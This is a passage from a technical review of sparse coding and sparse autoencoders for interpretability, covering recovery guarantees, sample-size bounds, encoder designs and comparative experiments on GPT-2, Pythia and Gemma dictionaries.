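The restricted isometry property involves every group of 2k atoms, so checking it directly is hopeless for a large dictionary. Coherence involves only pairs. As Valentin and colleagues explain, a code is unique, and both L1 minimisation and orthogonal matching pursuit can recover it, if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

To prove uniqueness, suppose that a weighted sum of 2k atoms were zero, and let c > 0 be the largest absolute weight. In the dot product of the sum with the atom that has this weight, that atom contributes c in absolute value, and each of the other 2k − 1 atoms contributes at most μc. The others can cancel c only if (2k − 1)μ is at least 1. When k is below ½(1 + 1/μ), that product is less than 1, so the sum can't be zero.

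There is a limit to how small μ can be when m vectors share d dimensions. The squares of all m² dot products between the atoms, including each atom's dot product with itself, must add up to at least m²/d. The atoms' products with themselves account for m of this total. Sharing the rest equally among the other m(m − 1) products gives the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

The three colour arrows reach the bound exactly. With m = 3 and d = 2, the bound is ½, which is the absolute cosine of the 120° angle between any two arrows.

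For d = 2,304 and m = 16,384, the bound is 0.0193. Its inverse is 51.8, so k must be below 26.4, and recovery is guaranteed for at most 26 active atoms even with the best possible dictionary. For d = 768, the width of DINOv2-B, and m = 16,896, the bound is 0.0353 and the limit is 14 active atoms. When m is much larger than d, the bound is close to 1/√d, so doubling the guaranteed number of active atoms takes about four times as many dimensions.

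| Condition | Largest k for d = 2,304, m = 16,384 | Largest k for d = 768, m = 16,896 |
|---|---|---|
| Spark, for almost every dictionary | 1,152 | 384 |
| d = k ln(m/k), constant dropped | about 745 | about 166 |
| Coherence, at the Welch bound | 26 | 14 |

The middle row depends heavily on the missing constant. If the constant were 5, the 745 would fall to 88, which is still more than three times the coherence limit.

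Coherence gives a much lower figure because it treats every overlap as if it were as large as the worst pair's and all of them added up in the same direction. The compressed-sensing result uses the fact that the overlaps in a random dictionary mostly cancel. A random dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions has a coherence of about 0.12, since some of its 134 million pairs are bound to be unusually close. At that coherence, the condition guarantees recovery only up to k = 4, even though compressed sensing shows that random dictionaries work well.

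Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so codes may still be recoverable when the conditions fail. In the earlier example, the network had added A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0), but orthogonal matching pursuit wrongly chose C = (2, 2, 1)/3. The coherence of these three atoms is 2/3, so the coherence condition guarantees recovery only for k = 1, and the example has k = 2. L1 minimisation with exact reconstruction must still find the right code, because the three atoms are linearly independent and every activation therefore has exactly one code.

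Learned dictionaries usually have coherence far above the Welch bound. A single pair of atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.9 limits the recovery guarantee to k = 1, and some DB-KSVD dictionaries contained almost exact duplicates. Valentin and colleagues therefore call coherence a blunt instrument. In a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, a high value shows that at least two are hard to tell apart but gives little information about the rest.

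### When the data determine the dictionary

These conditions all assume that the dictionary is known. In artificial tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, FISTA recovered codes almost perfectly at every scale when it had the true dictionary. When the dictionary also had to be learned, both their FISTA-based method and sparse autoencoders failed once the number of features became large.

In the theorems below, a dictionary is "unique" if every alternative differs from it only in the order, sign or scale of its atoms, because data cannot determine these.

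With k = 1, uniqueness needs just one sample per atom, because each activation is a multiple of a single atom and so gives that atom's direction. For larger k, Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the dictionary is unique if the data contain enough varied samples of every possible set of k atoms. They assume no noise, at most k active atoms in every code, and a true dictionary that satisfies the spark condition.

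The proof starts from the fact that all samples built from the same k atoms lie in the k-dimensional subspace those atoms span. Suppose a second dictionary also reproduces every sample with k atoms. If there are enough samples from one subspace, at least k independent ones must use the same set of atoms in the second dictionary, so that set spans the same subspace. Once this holds for every set of k atoms, the individual atoms must match, because each atom's line is the intersection of the subspaces that contain it. The second dictionary does not have to satisfy the spark condition, so any algorithm that reproduces such data exactly with k active atoms per sample has found the true dictionary.

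The drawback is the number of samples. If the non-zero coefficients are random, k + 1 samples from every set of k atoms are enough. With 50 atoms and k = 3, as in Aharon and colleagues' test of K-SVD, that is 78,400 samples, although K-SVD recovered atoms from only 1,500. With 16,384 atoms and k = 20, it is about 10⁶⁷. The theorem establishes that sparse data can determine a dictionary, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how many tokens to collect.

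Garfinkle and Hillar extended the result to noisy data, where the error in the recovered atoms grows in proportion to the noise. They also showed that the data needs to cover only some of the sets of k atoms, provided that each atom is the only one common to all the sets in which it appears, every atom appears in equally many sets, and the dictionary satisfies a version of the spark condition for those sets. For example, 100 atoms can be arranged in a 10-by-10 grid, with each row and each column forming a set of ten. Each atom is then the only one shared by its row and its column, so 20 sets replace the 17 trillion possible ones. Each set still needs an enormous number of samples. In this arrangement, if the learned dictionary has 105 atoms, the theorem still guarantees recovery of at least 95 of the 100 true ones.

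### Fewer samples under a random model

Much smaller numbers are enough if the coefficients follow a convenient random model. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, assume that

- the dictionary is square and invertible, so m = d
- there is no noise
- each coefficient is non-zero independently, with the same small probability, and its non-zero values are symmetric and rarely very large.

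Order m log m samples are then provably enough to make the factorisation unique, with high probability, among factorisations in which no atom is active in more samples than the most-used true atom. For m = d = 2,304, this is about 18,000 samples, ignoring the constant factor.

Each row of A records one atom's activity across all the samples. If two atoms are each active in 10% of samples, independently of each other, a combination of their rows is non-zero in about 19%. The true rows are therefore the sparsest that can be made by combining rows of X. This argument needs a square dictionary. With an overcomplete one, the rows of X span at most d dimensions, too few to contain all m rows of A.

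Even when the solution is unique, there may be no fast algorithm for finding it. Spielman and colleagues propose a fast algorithm that provably works with on the order of d² log² d samples and up to about √d active atoms per sample. With slightly more active atoms, algorithms of this type fail with high probability.

*Dictionary Identification*, by Gribonval and Schnass, analyses L1 minimisation itself. It also assumes a square dictionary and no noise. Coefficients are non-zero at random, and the non-zero values are Gaussian. If the atoms are sufficiently incoherent, on the order of m log m samples are enough for the true dictionary to be a *local* minimum of the total L1 norm with high probability. Some samples can have many active atoms under this model, so the result does not require every sample to be sparse.

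Showing that the true dictionary is a local minimum is a weaker guarantee than uniqueness, because it helps only an algorithm that starts near that dictionary. In simulations with two atoms in two dimensions, Gribonval and Schnass usually found no false minima, but this does not prove the same for thousands of atoms. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the local result to overcomplete dictionaries.

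### A lower limit on the number of samples

The results so far give sufficient sample sizes. Lower bounds are harder to prove because they must hold for every algorithm. The simplest lower bound comes from the fact that a dictionary can't be recovered if one of its atoms never appears in the samples. If k of m equally common atoms are active in each sample, seeing all of them takes about (m/k) ln m samples, as in the coupon collector's problem. For m = 16,384 and k = 20, that is about 8,000. If the atoms aren't equally common, the number of samples needed depends mainly on the rarest one.

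Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, add the effect of noise. They assume that every set of k atoms is equally likely, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property at order k with a constant of at most ½. Let SNR be the signal-to-noise ratio, the average squared length of Dα divided by that of the noise. For large n, their bound simplifies to

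total squared error ≥ about m²/(1,600 × SNR × n),

where the error is the sum of squared distances between the true and estimated atoms. It applies to the worst-case dictionary and to every algorithm, however slow.

At a fixed SNR, the number of samples n needed to keep this total over all m atoms below a fixed level therefore grows as m². Valentin and colleagues conclude that the number of samples must grow quadratically with dictionary size. To keep the *average* error per atom constant, however, the bound only requires n to grow in proportion to m.

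The constants in the bound, such as the error target, also make a big difference. With 16,384 atoms and an SNR of 1, a total squared error of 1 requires at least 168,000 samples. That target is very strict, since it corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.99997 between true and estimated atoms. For an average similarity of 0.995, the bound falls to about 1,000 samples, which is less than the coupon collector's minimum. DB-KSVD's 2.6 million activations easily exceed all of these figures, but the figures are lower bounds, so exceeding them doesn't show that the activations were enough.

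Jung and colleagues also cite two results on how many samples are enough to learn overcomplete dictionaries. Order m² log m samples are enough for algorithms that group together samples sharing an atom, if the atoms are incoherent and k is a vanishing fraction of m. For noisy data, order m³d samples are enough to ensure that the squared-error-plus-L1 objective has a local minimum close to the true dictionary.

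| Result | Samples | Value for m = 16,384, d = 2,304, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary: every atom appears | (m/k) ln m | 8,000 |
| Necessary: total squared error of 1, SNR of 1 | m²/1,600 | 168,000 |
| Sufficient: grouping algorithms | m² ln m, constant dropped | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Sufficient: local minimum near the truth | m³d, constant dropped | 10¹⁶ |
| Sufficient: Hillar and Sommer | (k + 1) for each set of k atoms | 10⁶⁷ |

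The SAEBench autoencoders were trained on 500 million tokens. In theory, that is more than the number necessary for recovery but less than the number sufficient to guarantee it.

### Dictionaries that are too small

A real network may have far more true features (F) than any dictionary has atoms (m). Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with m < F still recovers the most common features if it uses the right k and its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. They call this the recovery principle.

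Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and T(m) the sum of these probabilities over all features except the m most common. The theorem guarantees recovery of feature i if pᵢ is at least a constant times T(m). If the probabilities fall as 1/i², where i is the feature's rank by frequency, the guarantee covers about the √m most common features, ignoring the constant. That is only about 128 features for a dictionary of m = 16,384 atoms. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share. The proof also assumes that no feature is always accompanied by another, although a second version allows a simple form of hierarchy.

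If the principle holds, dictionaries of different sizes should share many atoms, which can be tested without knowing the true features. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the atoms in dictionaries of 4,096 atoms had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary up to 131,072 atoms. Dictionaries of 16,384 atoms trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

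These results are evidence that the atoms are not mostly arbitrary. They are weaker evidence that the shared atoms are the network's own features, because the training method could produce the same distorted directions each time. Embeddings of whole texts may also behave differently from activations on single tokens.

### What the objective itself implies

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) instead assumes nothing about how the activations arose. He derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the squared-error-plus-L1 objective, with non-negative coefficients and a learned constant vector.

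One condition concerns pairs of atoms. For two atoms with cosine similarity ρ that are both inactive in at least one sample, it reduces to requiring that, in some sample where the first atom is inactive, the second's coefficient is at least 1 − ρ times its average over all samples. Independent sparse features meet this condition easily. A "labrador" atom that is active only when a "dog" atom is active can't meet it unless the two point in the same direction, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both, even if the network represents both.

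Dorrell also considers what happens as m grows without limit. If several atoms reproduce an activation, a single new atom pointing in the direction of their sum can reproduce it equally well with a smaller L1 norm. With enough atoms, it is therefore optimal to give each activation vector its own atom. In general, adding an atom can lower the objective whenever some activation has a residual longer than λ, because an atom pointing along that residual would pass the threshold for being used. The objective can therefore favour the true features only if m is limited, and it provides no way to find the right limit.

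### Which assumptions can be checked

Coherence is easy to compute for the learned dictionary, but the result applies to the true features only to the extent that the learned atoms match them. The spark condition and the restricted isometry property cannot be verified at this scale. Testing random groups of atoms can reveal a violation but can't rule one out.

The true number of features and the true sparsity level are both unknown. The number of active atoms depends on the researcher's choice of λ or k, so it does not measure the true sparsity level. The noise level is also uncertain, because the residual mixes noise with any features the dictionary has missed.

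Features do not appear to be active independently of one another, based on a rough check of which learned atoms are active together. In one dictionary of 131,072 atoms, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one atom behaved like a subcategory of the other, as with "Jazz" and "Music". The theorems that guarantee recovery from the fewest samples all assume independence or something close to it.

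Researchers can check Dorrell's pairwise condition directly on learned codes. Dorrell tested 14 million pairs of atoms from an autoencoder trained on layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 small, and found no violations on English web text like the autoencoder's training data. Dorrell did find violations when the same autoencoder processed French, German or computer code. A violation shows that the dictionary is not optimal for that data. Finding no violations is weaker evidence that it is optimal, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Even an optimal dictionary may leave out features that the network uses.

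## Predicting the coefficients with an encoder: sparse autoencoders

The guarantees for L1 minimisation assume that a solver finds the best code for every activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the solver with an encoder, a fixed function that predicts the code from the activation in one pass. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder is a single linear layer followed by a ReLU:

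α = ReLU(W(x − b) + c).

Here W is a matrix with m rows and d columns, b is a constant vector of length d, and c holds one bias for each atom. A decoder then computes the reconstruction Dα + b.

The loss keeps the form of the sparse coding objective,

½‖x − b − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁,

and the atoms again have length one. What changes is what training can adjust. Sparse coding is free to choose a separate code for every sample. With 4,096 atoms and the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, that comes to about 33 trillion coefficients, nearly all of them zero. In the autoencoder, the same 2.1 million encoder weights have to produce all of these codes. This sharing of one inference procedure across a dataset is amortisation, and the amortisation gap is the quality it loses compared with solving for each code separately.

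### Training the encoder and dictionary together

Gradient descent updates the encoder and the dictionary together instead of alternating between them. The atoms receive the same gradient as in the simplest dictionary update.

As in the residual check, the encoder's gradient for an active atom i depends on how Dᵢ·r, the atom's dot product with the residual, compares with λ. Training raises the encoder's output for the atom on samples where Dᵢ·r exceeds λ and lowers it on samples where Dᵢ·r is smaller. A solver makes Dᵢ·r equal to λ for every active atom in every sample. An encoder can usually do this only on average, because it uses the same row of W for all the samples that activate the atom. No gradient passes through the ReLU where it outputs zero, so if the encoder wrongly leaves an atom off for some sample, training on that sample doesn't push the encoder to turn it on.

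An encoder with W = ηDᵀ and biases of −ηλ computes exactly the first step of ISTA. In the earlier example with three overlapping atoms, that step left all three active, although the best code used only one. Training can find better weights than these, but the encoder still computes each coefficient from x alone, without accounting for which other atoms are active. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues conclude from tests on images of handwritten digits that such encoders implicitly assume nearly perpendicular atoms, which limits their ability to extract correlated features. They propose an encoder that runs matching pursuit instead.

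### Why scale favours an encoder

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning methods before settling on an autoencoder similar to one that Sharkey and colleagues had tested on toy data. They worried that a strong solver might find features the network itself can't use, and they also wanted a method that could handle very large datasets. They found that training on more data made the atoms subjectively sharper and easier to interpret, and they believed that decomposing a model trained on a large and varied corpus required a very large sample of activations.

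Alternating methods must rerun their slower solvers whenever the dictionary changes. On graphics processors, the difference in speed between these solvers and an encoder can be much greater than the difference in the number of multiplications. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an ordinary autoencoder's encoder was about 11,000 times faster than orthogonal matching pursuit.

LISTA, which Gregor and LeCun introduced in 2010, falls between an iterative solver and a single-layer encoder. It turns a fixed number of ISTA steps into network layers and learns the weights of each. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, LISTA needs 10 to 20 layers to match the quality of codes that take FISTA more than 100 steps. But each layer contains an m-by-m matrix, where m is the number of dictionary atoms. For a dictionary of 16,384 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, that is 268 million weights per layer,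 compared with 38 million in a sparse autoencoder's whole encoder. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that one-pass prediction is most attractive when the dataset is large and the dictionary highly overcomplete, which is the case in most work on language models.

### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK encoders

A ReLU encoder trained with an L1 penalty shrinks its coefficients, as soft thresholding does. Newer encoders separate the choice of active atoms from the estimate of their strengths.

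A gated encoder uses two linear layers. One computes a gate value for each atom, and the atom is active only if this value is positive. The other computes the atom's strength. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) gives the loss, which has three terms:

- the error of the reconstruction from the gated code
- an L1 penalty on the positive gate values
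- the error of a second reconstruction, which uses the positive gate values as coefficients and a frozen copy of the decoder.

The third term is needed because the gate is a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. The first term therefore gives the gate layer no gradient, and the penalty alone would switch every atom off. The third term adds a second reconstruction, which trains the gate to detect atoms that help reproduce x. Its decoder is frozen, so this reconstruction does not directly change the dictionary to suit the shrunken gate values.

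JumpReLU keeps a single linear layer but gives each atom a learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. Training can then penalise the number of active atoms directly, with λ‖α‖₀ instead of an L1 penalty. This count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, because a small change in a threshold usually doesn't switch any atoms on or off, so training uses an approximate gradient estimated from values close to the threshold.

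TopK keeps the k largest outputs of the linear layer and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity level directly and there is no sparsity penalty.

The table compares the four encoders, each with three atoms, on two tokens. The column headings give the linear layer's outputs before any bias or threshold. The L1 encoder has a bias of −0.5, the gated and JumpReLU encoders have a threshold of 0.5, and the TopK encoder keeps two atoms.

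| Encoder | What controls sparsity | 1.4, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.4, 0.1, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | L1 penalty on the coefficients | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| Gated | L1 penalty on the gate values | 1.4, 0.6, 0 | 1.4, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | penalty on the number of active atoms | 1.4, 0.6, 0 | 1.4, 0, 0 |
| TopK | fixed k | 1.4, 0.6, 0 | 1.4, 0.1, 0 |

Only the L1 encoder shrinks the strong coefficients. TopK uses two atoms on the second token even though only one matches well, because k is the same for every token.

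Recent open releases have abandoned the L1 penalty. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides TopK autoencoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) also uses TopK, with k of 50 or 100 and roughly 32,000 to 128,000 atoms, and covers every layer of seven Qwen models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's release for its Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million atoms for models of up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues say that JumpReLU trades reconstruction error against sparsity slightly better than other designs.

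For Gemma, the sparsity penalty grows with the squared difference between the number of active atoms and a target, which ranges from 10 to 150. The researchers can therefore aim for a particular sparsity level without trying many values of λ. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that a further penalty prevented atoms from being active on too many tokens, and that training used a version of the Matryoshka loss.

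All these designs still compute the code in one pass, so they remove shrinkage without removing the amortisation gap.

### Why one layer cannot recover every code

O'Neill and colleagues proved that a linear layer followed by a ReLU cannot recover every k-sparse code when d is smaller than F and k is at least 2. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees that a solver can recover them all.

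The three colour arrows from the first section, where d = 2, F = 3 and k = 2, show why. Let w be the encoder's row for red. We leave out the biases for now.

- When only red is present, at strength 1, the output for red must be 1, so w·red = 1.
- When red and green are both present at strength 1, the output for red must still be 1, so w·red + w·green = 1 and therefore w·green = 0.
- The same argument with blue gives w·blue = 0.

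But the three arrows cancel, so red = −green − blue. That makes w·red equal to 0, when it has to be 1.

For any number of features F, let D be the true dictionary and W the encoder's weight matrix. Entry (i, j) of WD is the response of the encoder's row i to feature j's direction. The same steps show that this F-by-F matrix must be the identity, which has rank F, but its rank can't exceed d because every response passes through a vector with only d coordinates. With biases, the off-diagonal entries must still be zero and the diagonal entries must be at least 1, so the required rank is still F.

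The theorem requires exact strengths, which an interpreter may not need. If the encoder's rows are the colour arrows, red and green at strength 1 give outputs of ½, ½ and 0. The encoder has identified the right colours, and refitting would correct the strengths. It makes a worse mistake when green is at most half as strong as red, because green's output is then zero and the code misses it.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it establishes only that the encoder gets at least one code wrong, not how often errors occur or how large they are. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a one-layer encoder can find the right active atoms with high probability if the codes are random and the encoder starts near the true dictionary. These proofs do not conflict with the theorem, which is about recovering every possible code. The theorem does not apply to encoders with several layers,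 such as LISTA, because repeated refinement avoids the limit on rank.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* gives one estimate of the gap in practice by comparing a trained encoder with a one-shot version of orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks all its atoms at once and then refits their coefficients. In a sparse design with seven connections per atom, the two methods' choices of active atoms overlapped by about 82%, and refitting lowered the relative error by 0.024. This gap is small, but both methods choose their atoms in a single pass, and a solver that reconsiders its choices as it goes might differ more from the encoder.

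### Encoders and solvers on artificial data

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated activations from F = 16 known features in d = 8 dimensions, with k = 3 active in each sample. They compared a one-layer encoder with solvers and with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an encoder that has an extra hidden layer. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), computed separately for the codes and the dictionary.

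The first experiment trained the encoders to predict the true codes, which removes the need to learn a dictionary. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder did. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.

Next they fixed the dictionary at its true value and trained only the encoders, using reconstruction error. The MLPs' MCC was nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder's. Inference-time optimisation that started from the encoder's codes did best.

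When both the codes and the dictionary were unknown, which is the realistic case, the one-layer autoencoder, the MLP and inference-time optimisation on the autoencoder's dictionary predicted the codes about equally well. Full sparse coding, which learned its own dictionary, scored more than 10% higher. On recovering the dictionary, the MLP and sparse coding both beat the one-layer autoencoder by about 10%. Sparse coding kept its lead across almost all the combinations of F, d and k tested, and its lead was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible.

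When some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language, the lead shrank and MCC fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. Unlike in most language model work, the true coefficients came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. An encoder that ends in a ReLU can't output negative coefficients, which may explain part of its error. The tests did not include TopK or JumpReLU encoders.

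### A comparison on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods on 406 million tokens of web text, using the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, where d = 768. Each method learned a dictionary of m = 16,896 atoms. The iterative solver was a form of the locally competitive algorithm, with 100 gradient steps per batch. GPT-4o wrote and tested descriptions of 500 random atoms from each dictionary. The last column gives the median score for how well the descriptions predicted the atoms' activity, where 1 is perfect.

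| Method | Normalised squared error | Active atoms | Atoms never active | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative solver | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder reconstructed the activations better than the one-layer encoder while using fewer atoms, and its atoms had much clearer descriptions. This is evidence against the view that an encoder has to be simple for its atoms to be interpretable, but it doesn't show whether the network itself uses those atoms. The MLP encoder is also much larger, with about 149 million weights compared with 13 million for the single layer.

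The solver had the highest error, but this result is harder to interpret because it also used about half as many atoms as the other methods, and a sparser code normally has a higher error. All three methods used the same λ, but this did not give them the same sparsity. The solver also never produced exact zeros, so the figure of 18.6 counts only coefficients above 0.00001.

O'Neill and colleagues say that they had not optimised the solver for this scale, and that poor training probably explains sparse coding's low interpretability. Their experiments on artificial data support this, since replacing their gradient-based sparse coding with a standard implementation that uses least angle regression significantly improved recovery of both the codes and the dictionary. The GPT-2 comparison is therefore good evidence for a larger encoder, but weak evidence about sparse coding.

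### Feature combinations missing from training

An encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, whereas a solver needs only the dictionary and the activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether this difference matters when familiar features appear together for the first time.

Their artificial activations each contained k active features with strengths between 0 and 1. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. With F = 100 features and k = 10, for instance, it occurred with nine of features 2 to 50 in training and nine of features 51 to 100 in the test. Features 51 to 100 also occurred in training, but never with feature 1. A classifier was then used to predict from the codes whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5.

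The smallest case has three features in two dimensions, as in the colour example. If the training data combines red with green and green with blue, but never red with blue, the encoder receives no activations from the third of the plane between the red and blue arrows. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder failed on such a held-out pair. Adding a layer to the encoder made recovery nearly perfect for the familiar pairs, but the autoencoder still assigned every point from the new pair to features that had appeared together in training. The larger encoders that O'Neill and colleagues recommend may therefore not help with new combinations.

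FISTA with the true dictionary, by contrast, could still recover the new combinations. For F from 50 to 10,000, its MCC was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, and the classifier's accuracy on new ones was about 97%.

When FISTA also had to learn the dictionary, the results depended on the number of features, F. With up to 500 features, a classifier using FISTA's codes correctly classified 92% of new combinations, while a linear probe, here trained on the activations and the true feature strengths, correctly classified 83%. By F = 10,000, FISTA's MCC had dropped to about 0.3, although it still performed roughly as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. Autoencoder codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

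More data helped FISTA-based dictionary learning but not the autoencoders. With F = 100, d = 47 and k = 10, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 samples raised its MCC from about 0.5 to 0.98. ReLU and TopK autoencoders levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 samples. The JumpReLU autoencoder's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

Dictionary learning may have collapsed at large F because it had too little data per feature. If so, the collapse is not evidence of a limit on the algorithm. In the smaller experiment, each feature was active about 100 times in 1,000 samples and about 10 times in 100 samples. The experiments that varied F always used 5,000 samples, so each feature was active only about 10 times at F = 5,000 and about 5 times at F = 10,000. Around 70 of the 10,000 features would never appear.

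### Replacing the encoder but keeping the dictionary

To separate the encoder's errors from the dictionary's, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionaries of trained autoencoders and used FISTA to find new codes. For most types of autoencoder, the MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 whether the codes came from the encoder or from FISTA. With a dictionary learned using FISTA, the MCC reached 0.75 to 0.95 at smaller values of F. They concluded that the dictionary was the bottleneck.

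The autoencoders' atoms pointed in the wrong directions. At F = 5,000, the average cosine similarity between matched atoms and true features was only about 0.2 to 0.35 for the autoencoders and about 0.25 for FISTA-based dictionary learning. Rescaling the autoencoders' atoms made no difference because their lengths were already right.

The encoders also activated the wrong atoms. When 10 of 5,000 features were active, the ReLU encoder activated about 120 atoms, of which roughly one was correct. The TopK encoder activated the right number, but only 3% of its choices were correct. These figures don't measure the encoder's errors alone, because the researchers had to match atoms to features to count correct choices. If an atom points far from every feature, it is unclear whether activating it is correct.

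Some detailed results weaken the case against the learned dictionary. The main comparison ran FISTA with λ = 0.1, although the autoencoders had been trained with a weight of 0.0001. When the researchers tried other values of λ, FISTA on the frozen dictionary did best at around 0.5. With that value and F = 5,000, it reached an MCC of about 0.4 for some autoencoders, up from 0.25 with the encoder but still far below the 0.95 it achieved with the true dictionary.

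TopK was an exception at small scale. At F = 100, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true features, and FISTA on its frozen dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. In the separate experiment on training set size, the TopK encoder's own codes never exceeded about 0.45. The dictionary was good in this case, and most of the error came from the encoder. The paper is inconsistent about larger sizes, since its text states that TopK's advantage vanishes at scale, but a figure caption gives a cosine similarity above 0.9 for every F.

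### Probing Pythia and Gemma

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the methods on real language models with sparse probing. They trained classifiers on each method's codes for eight text classification datasets, covering subjects such as professions, product reviews and programming languages. The dictionaries had 2,048 atoms for layer 4 of Pythia-70M and 16,384 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows average test accuracy in per cent over three random seeds, with standard deviations for Pythia and standard errors for Gemma.

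| Model | Sparse coding with FISTA | Sparse autoencoder | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38 ± 0.07 | 92.21 ± 0.02 | 92.21 ± 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79 ± 0.06 | 94.63 ± 0.05 | 95.62 ± 0.04 |

On Pythia, the lead of 0.17 percentage points over raw activations is about the size of the variation between seeds and amounts to fewer than two of the 1,000 test texts in each dataset. The training set had only 50,000 tokens, so the result provides little evidence about autoencoders trained on hundreds of millions of tokens.

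The two sparse methods differ more clearly on Gemma. FISTA beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets, by between 0.31 and 2.24 points. It also beat raw activations on six datasets, but did slightly worse on programming languages and European parliamentary proceedings. Its average lead over raw activations was again only 0.17 points, a little over twice the standard error of the difference.

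Sparse probing does not test new combinations of features, because the training and test texts come from the same distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text. So far, the failure on new combinations has appeared only in artificial data.

### A weak encoder or a wrong dictionary

O'Neill and colleagues emphasise the limits of the encoder, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues emphasise those of the dictionary, but some of their findings agree. Better inference clearly improved the codes when O'Neill and colleagues supplied the true dictionary, but inference-time optimisation brought little improvement when the autoencoder had to learn its dictionary. A solver can't make up for atoms that point in the wrong directions, so a poor dictionary limits the result, and the encoder matters more once the dictionary is good.

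The frozen-dictionary test can't show why the dictionary is poor, because it replaces the encoder only after training has finished. During training, each atom moves towards the residuals of the samples on which the encoder activates it. If the encoder activates the wrong atoms, the dictionary learns from the wrong samples. A weak encoder could therefore cause the poor dictionary that the test later identifies as the bottleneck. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) makes the related, more general argument that each encoder design suits concepts organised in a particular way, which biases the concepts the autoencoder can find.

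Some of the failure may also come from training with too weak a sparsity penalty. In the smaller experiments, the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders activated about 90% of their atoms, so their codes were hardly sparse. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied λ for FISTA but do not report varying it when training the autoencoders. In Bal's toy network, a larger λ greatly increased the share of features that L1 autoencoders recovered. TopK, which enforces sparsity without a penalty, was the design that learned a good dictionary at F = 100. A larger λ might therefore fix part of the problem without a solver.

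An autoencoder's dictionary can also be a starting point for sparse coding. At F = 100, FISTA-based dictionary learning that started from the TopK dictionary raised the MCC on new combinations from 0.87 to 0.94 within 5 rounds of updates. It needed about 50 rounds to reach the same MCC from a random dictionary. At F = 5,000, with the same small training set, neither starting point produced a good dictionary.

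## What goes wrong when the settings or assumptions do not fit the features

In sparse coding, the researcher sets the dictionary size m and the penalty weight λ (or k, in designs that fix the sparsity level directly). Good values depend on how many features a layer represents and how many are active at once, but nobody knows either number for a real network. The method can also fail if the features don't fit the objective's assumptions, for instance when they form hierarchies or lie along curves.

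### Choosing m and λ when F is unknown

Tests on artificial data show how large the errors can be. In a 2022 toy study, researchers generated activations from F = 512 features with random directions in d = 256 dimensions, with about five features active in each sample. They trained autoencoders similar to the one Bricken and colleagues later used, trying many combinations of m and λ. They then matched each true feature with its most similar atom and averaged the cosine similarities.

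When the dictionary had as many atoms as there were features (m = F), recovery was good for L1 weights from about 0.03 to 0.3. (The study averaged the error over dimensions and the penalty over atoms, so these weights correspond to λ from about 0.0075 to 0.075 in this notation.) Dictionaries with F to 8F atoms also recovered the features almost completely, and quality fell only slowly beyond that. Larger dictionaries needed larger L1 weights, at least partly because the study divided the penalty by m, which made the same weight weaker as m grew.

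For a real network, the researcher has to recognise a good setting without knowing the true features. The toy data suggested three signs:

- Inactive atoms almost never appeared while m was at most F, but they did appear once m or λ was too large.
- Both terms of the loss stayed roughly level over the range of λ that gave good recovery.
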